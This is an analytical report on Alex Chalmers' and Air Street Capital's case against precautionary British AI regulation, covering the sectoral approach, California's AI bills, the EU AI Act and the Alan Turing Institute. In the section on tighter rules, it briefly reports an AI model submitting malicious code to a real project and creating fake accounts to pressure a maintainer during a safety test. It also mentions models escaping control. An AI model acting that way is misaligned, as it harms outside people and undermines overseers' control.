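# Alex Chalmers on British AI policy: the case for growth and against precautionary regulation

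## Who Alex Chalmers is and how British AI policy has changed since 2021

Alex Chalmers writes about technology policy and is an editor at *Works in Progress*, a magazine about scientific and economic progress, where they cover artificial intelligence (AI) and energy. They also write Chalmermagne, a newsletter on technology, finance and policy. In 2023 and 2024 they were a venture fellow at Air Street Capital, which its publishing arm, Air Street Press, describes as a venture capital firm investing in "AI-first" companies in Europe and North America. Their writing on Britain, together with the firm's, makes the case that the country should put building and using AI ahead of writing new rules for it.

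Britain has strong researchers and a well-regarded government body for testing AI, but firms in the United States and China develop most frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. MPs point out in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of these developers are outside British jurisdiction. A British government has more say at home, where it can decide how a hospital or a bank may use a model, which research bodies get public money, and how quickly anyone can add compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models.

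### Career and main texts

Air Street Capital lists Chalmers as a former venture fellow (2023–24) who has since worked as an independent researcher and writer. The State of AI Report's *2023 report launch* (2023) thanks Chalmers for helping to produce that annual survey of the field. Air Street published its two main texts on British AI policy in 2023–24 and wrote both as "we", so the opinions in them are the firm's, although Chalmers may have drafted much of the text. Only some of those opinions reappear in work that Chalmers signed.

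The main texts are:

- An essay from Air Street Press, published between August and October 2023, ahead of that autumn's AI Safety Summit. It is a defence of the government's decision to regulate AI without a separate AI law. Firm's voice.
- Air Street Press' *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition*, from the second half of 2024. This is the firm's submission to the review that became the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and covers public procurement, university spinouts, venture funds and compute. Firm's voice, though the introduction mentions that "Alex", presumably Chalmers, went to a roundtable on the review at 10 Downing Street.
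- An article in UnHerd (2025), dated 14 August, on the troubles of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Signed by Chalmers.
- Two articles for *Works in Progress* on nuclear power, also signed. One is about how France built 40 reactors in a decade. In the other, Chalmers, in *The bad science behind expensive nuclear*, traces the high cost of reactors to a theory of radiation damage that they consider dubious.

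Chalmers almost certainly also wrote a longer investigation of the Turing Institute, *How not to build an AI Institute*, although the copy listed as Muffett (2025) carries the name of the blogger who reposted it in May 2025. Readers were already quoting from the text on 27 March, in a forum thread by alexicon (2025), *What went wrong with the Alan Turing Institute?* The signed UnHerd article also closely repeats the investigation's diagnosis, including the universities' absence from pioneering AI research and the better reputation of the institute's defence team.

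Chalmers is also cited on the financing of technology companies. In *Restoring The Power Law*, the newsletter writer guywj credits Chalmers with many of the most important arguments about the British state's role in venture capital, though the specific proposals in that piece are guywj's own.

### The argument in outline

AI, on this account, is a general-purpose technology like electricity or computing. People use it across the whole economy, and its risks depend largely on the use. A model that reads medical scans needs different treatment from one that recommends games, and the medicines regulator already understands the scan reader better than a new AI agency would. This favours sectoral regulation, which leaves AI to existing regulators in areas such as medicine, finance and data protection. It counts against precautionary regulation, in which a government imposes rules because a harm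 might occur, before anyone has shown that it does. The larger danger for Britain is that it fails to build and use the technology. Its planning system holds up infrastructure and laboratories, its researchers lack compute, its universities take too large a share of the companies their staff start, and its public bodies make it very hard for start-ups to sell to them. Badly designed rules and institutions cause much of this, so a government that responds to AI with more rules and institutions is likely to make these problems worse.

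No single text contains all of that. The argument about regulation comes from Air Street, as do the complaints about planning, compute, universities and procurement. The pieces Chalmers signed are mostly about institutions, and they are not hostile to the state. In UnHerd, Chalmers saw a case for Britain doing its own research and development on drones, sensors and electronic warfare in a well-funded defence technology institute. Chalmers also blamed the Alan Turing Institute's condition on the government, for handing science policy to universities and research councils when it should have invested in "critical capabilities".

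A reader might agree that Britain builds too slowly and still want binding rules for the few companies developing the most advanced AI. This was roughly Labour's stated position when it won power in 2024, and it is close to what many MPs want now. Slow planning decisions are a reason to oppose an AI law only if such a law would go wrong in the same way.

### Air Street's declared interest

In the 2023 essay, Air Street Press acknowledged that Air Street invests in AI companies, that its doubts about the most pessimistic accounts of AI should therefore surprise nobody, and that this outlook shaped the argument.

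The disclosure is a reason to look closely at what the firm left out and to treat its forecasts of compliance costs with some caution, since the companies it invests in would pay them. It does not affect the truth of claims that anyone can check, such as Air Street's statement that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act did not cover foundation models (the large general models behind products like ChatGPT).

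Air Street's interest is also narrower than that of the AI industry as a whole. It backs young companies, and in the essay it criticised the biggest ones. It said the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers had set up in July 2023, appeared to be "a closed shop", and it warned that heavy rules would entrench a handful of incumbents. An investor in start-ups has an obvious reason to oppose a law that covers every AI company, but it is less clear that it would lose from one that covered only the largest developers.

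Self-interest is harder to rule out as a motive for some of the 2024 proposals. In its submission that year, Air Street asked the government to direct support to new fund managers, including "solo general partners", who run a venture fund alone. It also wanted lighter compliance rules for small funds, which it said spend £100,000 a year on compliance in Britain, compared with $30,000 in the United States. Air Street's team page lists one member of investment staff, Nathan Benaich, so the firm was arguing for funds much like itself, although it also proposed that managers with a track record over one or two funds should get no government help. Chalmers had left the firm by the time the two Turing pieces appeared in 2025, and their findings have little to do with the firm's interests.

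### British policy from 2021 to December 2026

Boris Johnson's Conservative government published a National AI Strategy in September 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, a former member of the government's AI Council, later told a parliamentary committee that it was "a good strategy" whose objectives were still relevant. But the Council's own 2021 roadmap left out large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, according to *How not to build an AI Institute*.

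In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper setting out a "pro-innovation" approach that left AI to existing regulators. The mood changed within months, as prominent researchers signed letters warning of human extinction. According to Air Street Press, by May the AI minister was writing to *The Economist* to deny that the British approach was "light-touch", a term the government had used. Ministers put an initial £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, and Sunak persuaded OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise early access to their most powerful models. In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

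Labour won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge that Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants the party to honour. Keir Starmer's government focused instead on using AI to raise growth and productivity, and at the end of July it commissioned Matt Clifford, the chair of a government research agency, to work out how. Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan came out in January 2025, and the government agreed to take forward every recommendation, according to Electric Insights' *The Government's AI plans will supercharge electricity demand*. From the left, Shearer and Davies (2026), in *Code Dependency*, called Labour's early rhetoric "bullish and deferential" and warned that its approach could reinforce the power of the large technology companies.

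In April 2026 the government launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund that buys shares in AI start-ups and offers them compute and rapid visa decisions. The fund is partly meant to keep companies that would otherwise move abroad or sell to foreign buyers as they grow, according to The Executive Magazine's *Britain bets £500M on its own AI future*. On 8 June the government announced a plan to spend £750 million on a national AI supercomputer for 2030. According to a summary on longform.social, £400 million of that is for next-generation chips, including £150 million that the government commits in advance to buying chips from start-ups and British firms. A minister's post, UK Sovereign AI's *24 months*, adds the goal of a trillion-pound British company.

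These programmes only partly follow Air Street's 2024 advice. The firm had called the Starmer government's cancellation of an earlier supercomputer "short-sighted and wrong", and it wanted the state to act as a customer for start-ups, as the state does when it buys chips in advance. But the firm also told Clifford that government is a poor direct investor and should stop buying into start-ups beyond Series A, usually a company's first large round of venture funding. That advice is hard to reconcile with a state fund that takes stakes in AI companies.

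Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Shortly before, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's circle did not see AI as a priority in itself and was trying to fit it into plans for decentralisation and public-service reform. In the new government's first week, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argued in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that it would also have to look abroad, because Britain had no guaranteed access to the best foreign models. They saw a large asset in the AI Security Institute, which was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

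By the autumn, regulation had returned to the centre of the debate. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government wanted to lead on AI rules but was struggling to agree how far they should go. The same month, ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

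The Commons committee published its report on 18 November. It found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and that the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The MPs' proposals included a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Their reasoning is a difficulty for anyone who sets growth against regulation, because they also want AI to spread through the economy. They cite estimates that it could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. They think AI will not spread unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

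On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the response: a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but announced no AI bill. Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirmed that international agreement would come before dedicated domestic legislation.

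As of 7 December 2026, the government has not introduced a dedicated AI bill, more than two years after Labour promised binding rules. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), published that day, reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained to the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. Air Street had defended the absence of an AI law in 2023 by arguing that existing regulators could do the job. Reynolds' reason is about Britain's bargaining position, and is compatible with believing that existing regulators are not enough.

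## The argument against a separate law for AI

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. It created no AI regulator and no licence for training a model. A lender that used AI to score applicants, for instance, would still answer to the financial regulator. The principles had no legal force at first, although ministers expected to give regulators a duty to have due regard to them later. A central government team would look out for risks that a single regulator might miss.

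Air Street Press defended this arrangement in an unsigned essay before the Bletchley Park summit. Chalmers may well have written it, since *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) lists Chalmers as the firm's Platform Lead and a regular writer for Air Street Press. But the firm named Chalmers as co-author of other work, including three issues of Benaich's newsletter, *Guide to AI*, between November 2024 and February 2025, so this report treats the essay as the firm's position.

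### The 2023 essay

The firm thinks regulation should not try to eliminate risk. The law controls many dangerous everyday things lightly because they are useful and few people misuse them. The danger of AI depends mostly on the setting, so people who know the setting should judge it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency already sets minimum standards for medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office has investigated facial recognition. The Financial Conduct Authority runs a "sandbox" where firms can test new products under supervision, and Air Street Press credited it with helping a generation of financial technology companies emerge.

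Critics had objected that this leaves gaps between regulators. The firm answered with the example of the personal computer. Britain never set up a "Government Office for the PC". It extended existing consumer standards to cover PCs and passed laws such as the Computer Misuse Act when specific problems appeared.

The history of the Computer Misuse Act supports Air Street's argument, but it also shows that waiting can leave a gap in the law. In the mid-1980s Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into British Telecom's Prestel service, including Prince Philip's mailbox. Prosecutors tried a forgery law, the House of Lords ruled in 1988 that it did not apply, and Parliament made unauthorised access a crime in 1990. Britain went about five years without a suitable law, and little harm came of it. Whether waiting makes sense for AI depends on how bad the first serious harm is likely to be. Air Street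 did not address this question, saying it did not want to "relitigate" the academic debate on AI safety.

Air Street objected to comparing imperfect markets with perfect states, a point it borrowed from the philosopher Chris Freiman. It argued that anyone who fears the white paper's monitoring team will lack money or a clear remit should fear the same for a new AI regulator. As warnings of how British rules turn out, it cited the planning system and the powers that the Digital Markets Unit, part of the competition regulator, was then seeking. These included routine intervention in product decisions, the right to alter remedies up to ten years later, and an end to appeals. Parliament passed a digital markets law in 2024, but companies can still seek judicial review under it and can appeal against fines on the merits.

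Freiman's point is good, but it also applies to sectoral regulators. A fair comparison would be between a real AI regulator, short of specialists, and existing regulators that are also short of specialists and have other work to do.

The rest of the case is that compliance rules favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over a large revenue in a way that start-ups and volunteer projects cannot. The firm expected the European Union's AI Act to put many providers of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, under the same burden as the largest technology companies. It also thought the Act showed how poorly a single large law suits a fast-changing field. Because lawmakers added foundation models late, many providers would face two overlapping sets of rules. The firm saw the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, as an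 earlier case of the same mistake, and wrote that large technology companies had welcomed it and been entrenched by it.

Air Street also thought that arguments over rules distracted politicians from more useful work. In another essay from the Sunak years, Air Street Press complained that every party's AI policy dealt with "inputs or the hypothetical regulation of outputs". The opposition was calling for large language models to be licensed like nuclear technology, while hardly anyone had a plan for how public services would buy and use AI.

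### What Air Street conceded

Air Street Press did not consider the British approach complete and had "genuine concerns" about resources. Regulators new to AI would need their own expert advice, because companies and campaign groups have their own agendas. Getting that advice would mean paying technical staff more than civil service pay scales allow, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of ambitious research, could already do.

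Air Street also thought the white paper too optimistic about liability. If a hospital relies on a model and a patient is harmed, the blame might lie with the model's developer, the company that built the product, or the hospital. The firm doubted that sectoral regulators in their current form could sort this out, and warned that the problem might arrive sooner than the government expected.

For frontier models, the paper recommended that Britain support the growth of independent evaluation and make red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, normal practice. It acknowledged that regulation might need revisiting or tightening "as capabilities develop further", and argued that nothing the government had announced would prevent this.

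These are large concessions, because a government that hired the experts, settled liability and paid for evaluations would be doing much of the work of an AI regulator, though without the power to stop a release. Air Street Press kept to this position in its 2024 submission to Matt Clifford, which listed building regulatory capacity among the "crucial areas of work" but left the detail to others.

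### GDPR and the EU AI Act as evidence

Air Street cited no study for its claim about GDPR, but economists have produced some good ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside suppliers of web technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, before and after the law took effect. In the week after enforcement began, sites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU users. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. The increase came mainly from companies owned by Google and Facebook, which gained relative share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect on advertising suppliers lasted.

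The damage to new entrants looks worse. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that launches of new apps fell by half.

The firm was broadly right that GDPR hurt small companies more than large ones, at least for a time. Its suggestion that the large companies wanted the law is less well supported. A year later, in Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, the firm wrote that Big Tech would have killed GDPR if it could, since any advantage over competitors probably did not justify the legal bills and fines. GDPR is also an imperfect guide to frontier regulation, because it applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, including very small ones, whereas Labour's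 2024 promise concerned a handful of developers.

The AI Act is a closer comparison, and its recent history partly supports the firm. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes an interview in which Gabriele Mazzini, the draft's principal author, later said that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with its main rules for "high-risk" uses due two years later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already cover. On 7 May 2026 negotiators reached a provisional deal to "simplify and streamline" the Act, according to Libertaria's *The Regulators Close* (2026). *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes with regret that lawmakers delayed and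 slimmed down key provisions.

The rules for high-risk uses can also apply to very small projects. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm describes building a tool in 20 minutes that sets pupils weekly quizzes and generates homework at their level. The Act would class it as high-risk because it evaluates learning and steers what pupils do next.

The firm also wrongly predicted, based on the European Parliament's draft, that each country would need a single AI authority, which would shut out agencies with expertise in areas such as health. Under the final Act, the authorities that already supervise medical devices generally keep that job when the devices contain AI, and financial supervisors have a similar role. The EU's AI law therefore includes a good deal of sectoral regulation, so the two approaches are less opposed than the essay suggested.

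Not all start-up investors share Air Street's view of the cost either. Uuk and Tamkivi (2025), in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, argue that European bureaucracy holds start-ups back but that this problem is separate from the AI rules. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but Sten Tamkivi is a partner at Plural, an early-stage European venture fund with much the same commercial interests as Air Street.

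### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In mid-2024 Air Street Press applied its views to SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety protocols and exposed them to liability if their models contributed to catastrophic harm. The version it criticised covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained in 2024 with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

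The firm thought this definition could cover far too many models, because more compute does not always produce better performance. If a company trained a mediocre model with a huge amount of compute, every model that performed as well might fall under the bill, including much smaller ones. A large company could do this on purpose to burden its competitors. The firm also objected that open-source developers would be responsible for what strangers did with their models. Developers would also have to show that a model could not make it easier to cause $500 million of damage, a test that Air Street said search engines and many libraries would struggle to pass.

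More of the essay is about the mistakes of the bill's opponents, who had relied on the charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were promoting regulation to crush smaller ones. Air Street considered this a poor argument against SB 1047, since Big Tech had not lobbied for the bill. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* had already argued during the Bletchley summit that some safety rules have nothing to do with capture, and that even challengers to the big companies were asking for government action.

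Air Street was nearly as critical of the slogan that governments should regulate uses and leave the technology alone. It called this "true to an extent", but pointed out that governments regulate radio frequencies, internal combustion engines and encryption standards as technologies. This is in tension with the 2023 essay, which relied heavily on the distinction between a technology and its uses. It means the firm can object to bad model-level rules on practical grounds, but can't reject all such rules in principle. The firm also told opponents that arguing for no action was "a doomed proposition", and that they should offer alternatives such as stronger regulators or clearer liability.

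Legislators addressed some of these complaints before passing the bill. The final text dropped the comparison with 2024 performance and covered new models only if they cost more than $100 million to train. It also required developers to take "reasonable care", which is much easier than proving a negative. Supporters' motives varied. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, the letter endorsing the bill from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA made the union sound mainly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. That fits Air Street's 2023 complaint that people present older grievances as reasons to regulate AI.

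Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. This is close to Air Street's argument from context. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is hard to reconcile with the precedent of the personal computer.

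A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Its fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It does not make developers liable for what other people do with their models. Most of Air Street's objections to SB 1047 therefore hardly apply to SB 53, and a British law modelled on it would leave out almost every company the firm is likely to back.

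### Gaps between regulators

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, criticised the sectoral approach for its gaps in coverage. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), it pointed out that large parts of the economy have no regulator, or only a partial one, to apply the white paper's principles. Nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment, for example. A patchwork of bodies oversees schools and the police, and government departments that use AI to administer benefits often have no direct regulator.

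Air Street answered claims of gaps by saying that regulation has always evolved to fill them. That argument works for medicine, where an agency with staff and legal powers can extend its rules to new software, but less well for a job applicant rejected by an automated system, because there may be no agency to extend the rules. The institute's criticism has since grown sharper. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer calling for a cross-sector AI bill quoted the institute's view that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

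These gaps can be filled without a law on frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute sees merit in the sectoral approach, and its paper *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* calls for better resources, powers and coordination for existing regulators, along with a clear plan to close the gaps over time. The institute does not want the government to put everything into its first AI bill. Air Street's concession about resources is consistent with this approach.

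### Regulating the model

Ritchie, who co-wrote a 2025 book chapter on the history of British AI regulation, accepts that sectoral regulation works well for some issues, but objects that it often puts duties on the wrong people. Suppose a regulator wants models to resist jailbreaking, where users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. It can ask a few developers, who know how to make models more resistant, or thousands of businesses that only use the models and can't. Asking the developers once would mean less regulation overall. Britain already regulates cars this way, with rules for drivers and separate seatbelt rules for manufacturers.

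This is a strong reply to Air Street because it starts from the firm's own aim of keeping compliance costs low. But it works only if sectoral regulators drop their own versions of the same demands. Otherwise, businesses would face the double regulation that the firm criticised in the EU.

Ritchie argues that some dangers do not belong to any one sector. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or escape human control and do damage that no user asked for. The AI Security Institute can warn ministers about such a model, but it cannot make a developer cooperate or fix anything. Ritchie proposes enforcing what most frontier companies have already promised. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, they agreed to identify and manage risks, test models before release, and be open with governments about how they do it. The book chapter *From Turing to Tomorrow* likewise proposes a flexible regulator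 that would apply broad principles to only the most advanced development.

Opponents worry that companies would share less information with the institute if a regulator might use it against them. Ritchie takes this concern seriously and would keep the two bodies separate, with strict limits on what they can share with each other. Ritchie also cites polls, including one from December 2025 in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator. The polls show that a law would be popular, but they aren't evidence that it would work.

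Ritchie's case is weakest on foreign developers. Ritchie expects a regulator to give Britain more bargaining power with them, because it would have something to trade, while opponents fear that Britain would lose access to new models if it passed such a law. Neither side offers much evidence. Ritchie usefully points out that keeping a model out of Britain would protect the country if the model too easily has sexual conversations with children, but would do much less if it helps someone abroad start a pandemic.

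### Whether the condition for tighter rules has been met

Air Street named no threshold when it wrote that better models might call for tighter rules, but by any reasonable reading, capabilities have advanced a great deal since 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. GPT-4, the leading model when Air Street wrote, managed a few minutes.

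METR's tasks are largely software work, and a model can be very capable without being dangerous, so evidence about behaviour matters more here. In July 2026, during a test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted, but Leicht's *Locked Down* lists attacks from inside the institute's testing environments among the signs that no one controls frontier systems.

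An incident like that is difficult for a purely sectoral approach. It happened during testing, before any hospital or bank had used the model, so there was no context of use that a sectoral regulator would know best. The firm's condition has been met, at least for the few companies that build frontier models. The evidence is a much weaker reason for new rules on the thousands of businesses that use AI in ordinary ways, where the argument from context still holds up well.

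Air Street's essay ended by praising Sunak for securing early access to frontier models "without having to pass a single sentence of legislation". Voluntary access has proved valuable but unreliable. *TIME* confirmed in August 2025 that Google DeepMind had not given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has told the EU's AI Office about one from July 2026, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But the duty to report depends on a single definition, whose scope is uncertain.

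British ministers have given several reasons for holding back from a separate AI law. Breese reported in October that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, since it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. These limits offer no protection from models that companies build elsewhere. The inspection clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would offer more. International rules might offer more still, but Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, warns that Britain would need the support of both the United States and China.

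Chalmers' own view of all this is uncertain, because the articles they have signed since leaving Air Street deal with other subjects.

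## The Alan Turing Institute as an example of a failed public institution

Air Street argued against an AI regulator partly because Britain designs public bodies badly. Chalmers' most detailed example is the Alan Turing Institute. Chalmers published an investigation of it, *How not to build an AI Institute*, in Chalmermagne in spring 2025, after speaking to current and former staff, research funders, academics and civil servants. Muffett credits Chalmers with the investigation and links to it in *A drinking game based on mentions of ‘stakeholders’*.

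Much of the testimony is anonymous. People in a small field who depend on the same few funders have good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers can't tell whether a source had recently lost a job or a grant. The parts based on public material, such as the institute's strategy and conference programmes, deserve more weight.

### An institute in the hands of five universities

In the 2014 Budget the chancellor, George Osborne, promised £42 million over five years for a data science institute named after Turing. Its vague goals were to work with other data projects and attract talent and investment. The government left the details to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds research and postgraduate degrees. More than 20 universities applied to take part, and EPSRC chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick.

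Chalmers thinks most of the later trouble came from handing the institute to universities. Academics who became Turing fellows kept their main jobs and often worked at the institute for no more than a couple of days a week, so it struggled to build skills or a culture of its own. One former employee described "a set of sole traders" with little reason to collaborate.

The founding universities both funded the institute and received grants from it. Each appointed a liaison director whose real job, according to Chalmers, was to win as much of the institute's money as possible for their own university. By Chalmers' figures, the five founders paid in £5 million in 2019 and received £9.8 million in grants, while newer members paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million.

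The £8 million figure for contributions looks right, since the Alan Turing Institute says eight universities joined in 2018, which fits a fee of £1 million each. The grant figures are Chalmers' own, and the Charity Commission's *Financial history* cannot confirm them because it starts with the year to March 2021. It does support Chalmers' claim that the institute has spent over a quarter of a billion pounds since it opened, as spending was about £229 million in the five years to March 2025 alone.

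Even if the 2019 figures are exact, calling the founders' gains "profit" is misleading, because a university has to carry out the research that a grant pays for. The 13 universities together paid in £13 million and got back less than £13.8 million, so the founders gained roughly what the newcomers lost. This is good evidence that the founders did better than the other members, but weak evidence that universities as a group made money from the taxpayer that year.

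Chalmers also describes the institute as a subsidised consultancy. From 2016 it forecast flight demand with British Airways, worked on telecoms fraud with Accenture and improved Android game recommendations for Samsung. Chalmers does not question the quality of this work, but asks why a national institute was doing it when companies could have hired academics or consultants directly.

### The charge that it missed language models

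The institute added AI to its remit in 2017 at the government's request. That year, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind large language models. Chalmers' most serious criticism is that the institute then overlooked these models until ChatGPT made them famous.

The best evidence is public. The institute's 2023 strategy, Turing 2.0, mentioned large language models once in 66 pages. At its main conference that year, the only talk on generative AI came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic. Michael Wooldridge, who directed the institute's research on foundational AI from 2022 to 2024, was still comparing language models to a phone's text prediction in 2023. (Chalmers at first described Wooldridge as a current member of staff, as the institute's website did, and later corrected this.)

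Senior researchers at the institute replied that language models had surprised the whole world. Chalmers points out that the State of AI Report covered the models in 2019, and that British newspapers reported OpenAI's decision that year to hold back GPT-2. His answer is fair, since a national institute should notice what specialists are reading.

Chalmers goes too far, though, in saying that the institute's output did not mention language models until early 2023. In 2021 researchers from the institute and Oxford published HateCheck, a set of tests for hate-speech detectors, and tried it on detectors built from BERT, an early language model from Google. Some of the institute's researchers were using language models by then, even if its leaders had no plan for them.

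The investigation blames this on British computer science, whose senior figures were stronger in older approaches to AI and doubted that deep learning would keep improving. This explanation is also too sweeping, because Oxford's Visual Geometry Group produced one of the most widely used image-recognition networks of the 2010s. But it may well describe the academics who had the most influence over the institute.

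Chalmers thinks sceptical academics and "left-leaning" middle managers steered the institute towards commentary on ethics, much of which restated familiar problems. Chalmers contrasts the Turing with the Vector Institute in Toronto, which built an open-source tool for finding and correcting bias in training data. But Vector also relies heavily on professors who keep their university posts, so university involvement alone can't explain the Turing's problems.

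In an allegation that is impossible to check, a former government insider told Chalmers that the institute took 18 months to produce Covid analysis that a competent team could have finished in one month, and that the analysis arrived too late to be useful.

### Wider causes

Chalmers traces the failure to three habits of British government. One is that ministers keep changing direction. They chose seven different sets of priority technologies between 2012 and 2023. Another is adding goals to existing projects, which Chalmers' friend Joe Hill calls "everythingism". The government gave the institute a role in funding financial technology before it had opened, and a data ethics group followed a select committee report in 2016.

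The third habit is relying on universities for research. Britain has historically put 80% of its non-business research and development through them, compared with 40–60% in many similar countries. Chalmers takes these figures from the Nurse Review, a government-commissioned study of British research organisations.

The funding rules reinforce this. Research councils typically pay only 80% of the full cost of a university project. On a £1 million project, the university has to find the other £200,000, which it can take from overseas students' fees or its share of an annual block grant of about £2 billion. An independent laboratory has neither source of income, so it finds it much harder to compete.

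This account convincingly explains why officials turned to universities in 2014, when few other bodies were large enough to do the job, but not why they gave five universities so much control. That was a separate choice and would have been easier to avoid.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils, is reorganising its £8 billion annual budget around national priorities and growth, and has paused several major grant schemes in the meantime, according to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model*. Chalmers might welcome the clearer priorities, but researchers will also see this as another change of direction.

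### The funder's review and the academics' replies

An independent panel that reviewed the institute in 2023 for EPSRC, its main funder, judged it more favourably than Chalmers does. In the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the panel found "clear value" in the institute's work and strong evidence of high-quality research. It praised the research engineers and singled out work on verifying fairness in AI models and on digital simulations of energy grids and farming. It recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding, provided the institute met four conditions.

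The panel largely agreed with Chalmers on governance. It wanted a board that represented more than the founding universities, and it heard from researchers who felt shut out or saw the institute as a competitor. It also found that financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute spent all its public money. The four conditions were a new governance structure, clarity about what the strategy would achieve, a business plan and a five-year financial plan.

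Chalmers calls the review "politely scathing" about the quality of the Turing 2.0 strategy, among other things. But in its summary, the panel supported the strategy's tighter focus on defence, the environment and health, and mainly complained that the institute had no clear plan for delivering it. Jean Innes, the chief executive, replied in March 2024 that the institute had already rewritten its constitutional documents. Chalmers' statement a year later that the founders held a board majority and veto rights may therefore have been out of date.

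The panel and Chalmers also judged the institute by different standards. The panel mostly assessed the quality of the research and whether the institute added to what universities already did. Chalmers asked whether Britain had gained an organisation that could tell ministers what developments to expect and help them respond, which an institute can fail to do even if it publishes good papers.

Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute plans revamp in face of criticism and technological change* quotes Innes defending the institute's "really great achievements" while accepting that it had to change and concentrate on a few practical problems. In its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the institute likewise promised fewer projects with more impact. It also had financial reasons to cut back, since its spending exceeded its income by about £8 million in the year to March 2024 and £9 million the year after.

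Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist and academic insider, shares much of Chalmers' view. In the slides *Ten years of Turing* (2025), he calls the institute's initial set-up "daft" because it was both exclusive and fragmented. But he also blames the government for undermining the institute's research independence, and calls the funder's review late and badly ambiguous.

Other academics object to the direction of government policy since ChatGPT's release. Wendy Hall condemned a "tech bro takeover" of AI policy and accused ministers of ignoring cutting-edge university work. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning whose post DeepMind sponsors, called the government's discussion of human-level AI "appalling" and complained that it celebrated big technology companies for solving problems nobody knew they had.

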